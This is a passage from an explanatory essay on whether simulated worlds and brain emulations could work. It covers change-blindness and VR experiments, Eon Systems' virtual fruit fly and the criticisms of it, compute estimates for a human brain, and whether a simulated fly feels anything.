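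Experiments on *change blindness*, the failure to notice large changes in a scene, help explain why crude surroundings can be good enough. In 1997 Ronald Rensink and his colleagues showed people a photograph that alternated with an altered copy, separated by a blank screen lasting less than a tenth of a second. People took about eleven seconds on average to find a change in a less interesting part of the scene. Without the blank screen, they found it in about one second, because the change itself drew their attention.

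In 1998 Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin found a similar effect outside the laboratory. An experimenter asked 15 pedestrians for directions. During each conversation, two men carried a door between the experimenter and the pedestrian, and a second experimenter swapped places with the first behind it. Only seven pedestrians noticed that they were talking to someone else.

Missing the changes doesn't prove that these people had been seeing very little, because they might have seen the whole scene in detail and forgotten most of it during the interruption. Removing detail while people are looking is more informative. In the 1970s, George McConkie and Keith Rayner tracked people's eyes as they read from a screen and scrambled all the text outside a small window that moved with their gaze. People read normally as long as the window reached about fifteen letters to the right of the letter they were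 looking at.

In 2020, Michael Cohen and his colleagues tested whether people in virtual reality would notice missing colour. People wearing headsets looked around real-world scenes while the computer removed the colour from everything outside the centre of their gaze. In the most extreme version, less than 5 per cent of the display was in colour, yet almost a third of the people noticed nothing wrong. They presumably thought the whole scene was colourful because they saw colour wherever they looked.

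People in virtual reality can be mistaken even about the shape of the space they are walking through. A headset can turn the scene very slightly as someone walks, so that they correct their course without realising it. Frank Steinicke and his colleagues found in 2010 that people could believe they were walking straight while following a circular arc with a radius of at least 22 metres.

Bostrom's suggestion that a simulation could fill in details only when somebody looks therefore has some experimental support. But an object has to be there when the person looks, and it has to be the same object they saw yesterday. Beth may not notice the pattern on a plate at the edge of her vision, but if she chips the plate on Monday, she will expect to find the chip on Tuesday. The experiments also last only minutes or hours, and few people in them look for errors in the simulation. It would be much harder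 to hide errors from an inhabitant who had a microscope and forty years to look for them.

What people already know also matters. At the virtual concert, some people noticed that the drummer was out of time, and one noticed that nobody was smoking, though some of a London audience in the 1980s would have been. In October 2026, *Inducing and measuring identity levels in professional rugby players* reported on players who experienced scoring a try in virtual reality. Established professionals rated the scene about 19 points less plausible than aspiring professionals did. Players with more experience of virtual reality gave higher ratings, perhaps because they had learned what to expect from it.

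This suggests that the same simulated world could seem more ordinary to Beth, who was born there, than to Alice, who remembers ours. Alice knows how rain smells and how her stairs creak, and might miss these things for years if the programmers left them out. Beth would have no other world to compare hers with. If cups had always flown to the table when she touched them, she would presumably find that no stranger than we find magnets.

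Some of the remaining problems are specific to headsets and would not affect either woman. At 15 images a second, each image stays on the screen for about 67 milliseconds, and a living brain keeps working in the meantime. A program could pause Alice's brain until the next image was ready, so she would see her mountainside move smoothly however long the computer took to produce each one.

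## Brains simulated so far

Alice and Beth are imaginary, and nobody has simulated a brain that could live as they do. The closest anyone has come to a simulated animal in a simulated world is a fruit fly that Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, showed in a video in March 2026. The fly walks over sand towards slices of banana, stops to brush dust off its antennae, then walks on and starts to eat. A display beside it shows activity in a simulated brain. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

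Eon Systems made few of the parts of its virtual fly itself. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the fly as a combination of existing brain models and an existing body model.

### The wiring map

A *connectome* is a map of an animal's neurons and the synapses that connect them. To make one for the fruit fly, researchers cut the brain of a single adult female into very thin slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software then traced each neuron from slice to slice, and scientists and volunteers corrected its mistakes. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports 139,255 neurons with 54.5 million synapses between them. The finished diagram includes fewer than half of the about 130 million synapses that software detected in the whole brain.

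Reports differ on how many neurons Eon's simulated fly brain has. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* gives over 125,000, and others give 139,255 or about 140,000. The numbers come from two versions of the same brain map. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports that version 630 had 127,978 neurons and that its visual regions were only about 80 per cent complete. Version 783 has all 139,255. Most of the neurons missing from the earlier version were light-sensitive cells of the eye. The model Eon started from was built on version 630 and has 127,400 neurons, although Eon gives its size as about 140,000.

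### A very simple neuron

That model comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. It reduces each neuron to a voltage, *v*, and an input, *g*, which change as follows:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

The first equation makes the voltage drift back to its resting value, V_rest, unless input pushes it away. The second makes the input fade. The resting value is −52 millivolts, and a neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45. Its voltage then resets, and 1.8 milliseconds later the input to each neuron it contacts changes by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, rising if the firing neuron is excitatory and falling if it is inhibitory. T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5, so a sudden input raises the voltage by only about 16 per cent of the input's size before fading. It therefore takes about 160 excitatory synapses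 acting at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one value, the 0.275. They took the other values from earlier research and used the same ones for every neuron, so neurons in the model differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

This was enough to reproduce part of a fly's feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its mouthpart, the proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the model, MN9 fired every time the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only 1 run out of 100. This is strong evidence that the response depends on the fly's specific wiring.

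The model also made a new prediction about a group of taste neurons that other researchers had suggested attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, though less strongly than the neurons that detect bitterness. Shiu and colleagues then used light to activate the same neurons in living flies. The flies became less likely to extend the proboscis for weak sugar, but still did so for strong sugar, as predicted.

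### What the accuracy figures measure

Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon, wrote in his announcement, which Human Progress reprinted, that the brain model had "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". Shiu and colleagues report overall figures of 91 and 84 per cent. These are the results behind the three numbers:

| Accuracy | Predictions tested |
|---|---|
| 95% | Whether activating each of 106 types of neuron would lift the proboscis (101 correct) |
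| 91% | All 164 predictions that could be checked, including those 106 |
| 84% | The other 58, such as which neurons respond to water |

The 95 per cent figure seems to come from the first test, which covered a single mouth movement. It is less impressive than it sounds. Only 14 of the 106 types lifted the proboscis in living flies, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. The model identified 10 of the 14, with one false alarm. That is much better than guessing, but the 84 per cent figure is a fairer measure of how well the model works. None of these figures is about Eon's virtual fly, which came later.

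Experiments had shown that a type of neuron called Usnea is important for feeding, but the model wrongly predicted that silencing it would make no difference. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works partly by releasing neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model leaves out. They blocked a gene that flies need to make these signals, in Usnea alone, and the flies behaved as if the neuron had been silenced. This supports Godfrey-Smith's warning that a copy of a brain may have to include much more than which neurons fire.

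### The body

Eon's virtual body is NeuroMechFly, developed at the Swiss university EPFL. It has 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate* describes the second version, which added simulated eyes and antennae. A physics program calculates the forces on the body and its contact with the ground.

The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds:

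1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. If a leg touches sugar, for example, taste neurons fire, and virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.
2. The activity spreads through the brain model.
3. The program reads a few *descending neurons*, which carry signals from the brain to the body. One sets the walking speed, two control turning and others start grooming. MN9 starts feeding.
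4. Separate controllers turn these signals into movements of the joints, which change what the fly senses next.

Eon compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, because the brain model directs the body without controlling each leg. Controllers that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies move the legs. Eon chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body, and admits that these choices were somewhat arbitrary. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons. Most of the visual activity in the video comes from a second brain model and has little effect on what the fly does, so Eon calls it "decorative". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) notes that the simulated fly can't fly and only flaps its wings on the ground.

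### "A real uploaded animal"

Andregg wrote that the fly "is, in our view, a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex. Some of his sharpest critics want brain emulation to succeed and worry that exaggerated claims will discredit it. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation, says in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the video shows a "puppet effect". The body already has routines for walking and grooming, and the brain model acts as a switch that starts them. The foundation thinks this body could also look like a fly if a random signal or a model of another animal's brain controlled it.

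Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* makes the same point with a short program that grooms if there is dust, feeds if there is sugar, and otherwise walks forward. Its author expects a video of this program to look much like Eon's. Eon did not simulate any of the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons coordinate a real fly's legs.

Other virtual flies support this criticism. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks, flies and steers by sight. It is controlled by an artificial neural network trained on recordings of real flies, without a wiring map. It can do things that Eon's fly can't, but it isn't a copy of a particular fly's brain.

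A group at the University of Washington connected a virtual fly's body to the wiring of a worm. In *The digital sphinx*, sensory signals from the fly pass through a network based on the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has no legs. A second, artificial network learns by trial and error to turn the worm network's output into leg movements, and the virtual fly walks like a real one. According to The Transmitter, Eon had approached two of the group's members, Brunton and John Tuthill, about working together in 2025, but nothing came of it.

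The sphinx shows that realistic walking is no evidence of a realistic brain. But it differs from Eon's fly, because Eon set the connections between brain and body by hand instead of training a network to make them work. One reviewer pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm. The reviewers asked the group to repeat the experiment with shuffled or random wiring, as Shiu and colleagues had done with their model.

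Eon could run the same test by shuffling its fly's wiring. If the fly still found the banana and cleaned itself, the map would be contributing nothing to the behaviour. Shiu's results suggest that feeding and grooming, at least, would suffer. In its account, Eon describes no such test and says that the fly is not yet proof that an animal's behaviour follows from its brain's structure alone. That caveat is reasonable, and it doesn't fit well with calling the fly an uploaded animal.

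The fly is also missing much of what changes an animal's behaviour from one moment to the next:

- It can't learn, because its connections never change.
- It has no hunger, tiredness or hormones. A real fly that has eaten enough loses interest in sugar, but nothing in the model would make this one full.
- Its neurons have no shape, and they all obey the same equations.
- It has few senses that affect what it does, and only a handful of behaviours. It can't yet run away from a threat.

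It is also unclear which fly Eon could have uploaded, because the brain map came from one insect and the body from another. Carboncopies asks whether the model has any of the mapped fly's memories. This would be hard to check, because there seems to be no record of what that fly had learned.

### Newer maps and missing recordings

Philip Shiu, who helped build Eon's fly, also led the work on the brain model and helped write *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. In it, Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the animal's neurons. Shiu's model just qualifies, with 127,400 out of 139,255. They also grade models on several other scales. Eon's fly would score well for its wiring, but at the bottom for learning and for the chemical signals that alter how neurons respond. They found no model of any animal that scored highly on every scale.

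Carboncopies says the real test of an emulation is whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as the animal's. Nobody can yet apply this test to a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The most complete recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain in young zebrafish and half the neurons in *C. elegans*, and they are usually too slow to catch individual firings.

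*C. elegans* is a discouraging case. Scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, and some computer models of it crawl and reproduce simple behaviours. But in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student working on emulation, says that nobody has succeeded in emulating its brain activity. He concludes that a wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. That may be too strong as a general rule, given how much Shiu and colleagues got from the fly's wiring. But they also had to predict which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. When they assumed that the chemical messenger glutamate was excitatory instead of inhibitory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

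Better maps of the fly have appeared since Eon's video. In September 2026 an international team published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, with 166,700 neurons according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) explains that the map allows the first comparison of male and female brains at the level of single synapses. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reports on another map that joins the brain to the nerve cord. The team that made it found that many local groups of neurons control walking and flying, rather than a central command.

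These maps could help answer the complaint about puppets, since researchers could now try to simulate the nerve cord instead of using a ready-made walking controller. They would still need to know how the neurons drive the muscles. Andregg says Eon plans to scan a fly's brain and body together.

Eon also plans to emulate a mouse's brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years, according to The Decoder. Researchers quoted by the McGovern Institute expect it to take 10 to 15 years just to map a mouse's brain. AI tools may shorten that, because they have already made tracing neurons far cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm map and costs about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, a mouse's neurons would cost $7 billion and a person's 86 billion neurons $8.6 trillion. Mammals' neurons may cost more than that, because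 they are larger and harder to trace.

### The arithmetic for a human brain

Computing power is probably less of a problem for simulating a human brain than data. Bostrom gave two estimates of the computing power required. The lower one, from Moravec, starts with the part of the retina that sharpens contrast, which scientists understand fairly well. Scaling up the computing power needed to do the same job gives about 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole brain. The higher estimate, 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, comes from multiplying the number of synapses by how often they carry signals. For example, 10¹⁴ synapses carrying 100 signals a second each would give 10¹⁶.

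Zanichelli and colleagues make a more detailed estimate for the mouse. Each neuron needs between 0.3 and 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, depending partly on whether the program treats it as a single point or divides it into five compartments. If human neurons need the same, a human brain requires

86 billion × 0.3 to 4 million ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

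86 billion × 15 to 30 kilobytes ≈ 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory.

This agrees quite well with Bostrom's higher estimate, which is more than twenty years older. El Capitan, a supercomputer in California, has performed more than 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, five times the top of the range, and has about five petabytes of memory. A single Blackwell Ultra, a recent AI chip, holds 288 gigabytes, so storing the brain would take about 4,500 to 9,000 of them, far fewer than the largest AI data centres have.

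Every simulated neuron also has to send signals to thousands of others, many on different chips, and Zanichelli and colleagues think moving this data is a bigger obstacle than the calculations. They don't estimate how much data would have to move, because that depends on wiring nobody has mapped. An emulation would also need far more computing power if it had to include the chemistry inside each synapse, which Bostrom allowed might be necessary. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but they used simplified neurons and only wanted to find out whether computers could manage it. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped in enough detail to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole, and scientists had fully checked only 104 of its 16,000 or so neurons.

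Bostrom thought that simulating the surroundings would take little extra computing power, because the program needs to calculate only what the inhabitants could notice. But it may have to simulate every logic element of a computer inside the simulation, because the computer's users can check its results. He suggested that the simulator could keep track of what everybody believed, see when somebody was about to observe something microscopic, and fill in the details then. If someone noticed a mistake anyway, the simulator could edit their brain or go back a few seconds and try again.

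The first part of this is sensible, and video games already work in a similar way. The second part is harder. Somebody could run a copy of a brain without understanding it, but to edit out a particular suspicion they would have to find it among billions of neurons. No one can yet do that even for a fly. Under such a system, Beth's life might seem ordinary to her only because somebody kept removing the evidence against it.

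Bostrom estimated that simulating all of human history would take 10³² to 10³⁵ operations. That looks low, because a hundred billion people living for fifty years each, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, would take about 10³⁴ to 10³⁷. But the difference hardly affects his argument, because he imagined a computer with the mass of a planet that could perform 10⁴² operations per second.

### Whether the fly feels anything

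Experiments on simulated flies can show how much of an animal's behaviour follows from its wiring. Researchers can shuffle the connections, silence a neuron or add a missing chemical signal, and compare the result with a living fly. They could gradually learn from this how much detail an emulation needs to behave like the original, which is part of what Chalmers and Godfrey-Smith disagree about.

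"We don't know what its experience is - nobody does," Andregg wrote of the simulated fly, adding that Eon takes seriously the possibility that it feels something. Scientists don't agree on whether even living insects have experiences. A perfect emulation, in which every neuron fired exactly when the real one would, wouldn't settle the question. Someone who thought that flies feel nothing would expect the same of the copy, while someone who thought that they do feel would still have to decide whether a conventional computer could, and some theories say that none can. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that we have no theory of consciousness good enough to make us trust any measurement of it, and that a measure that worked for human brains might not work for machines.

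People can tell us whether they think they are conscious, and Karnofsky's parity of reasoning argument relies on a digital copy that can do the same. A fly has no opinion about whether it is conscious, so a perfect copy of one wouldn't either. The human-sized simulations don't reproduce the brain of anyone who could have such an opinion. Chatbots can discuss their own consciousness at length, but they don't copy anyone's brain. The argument would apply to a real machine only if somebody emulated a person well enough for the emulation to think about the question and answer it.
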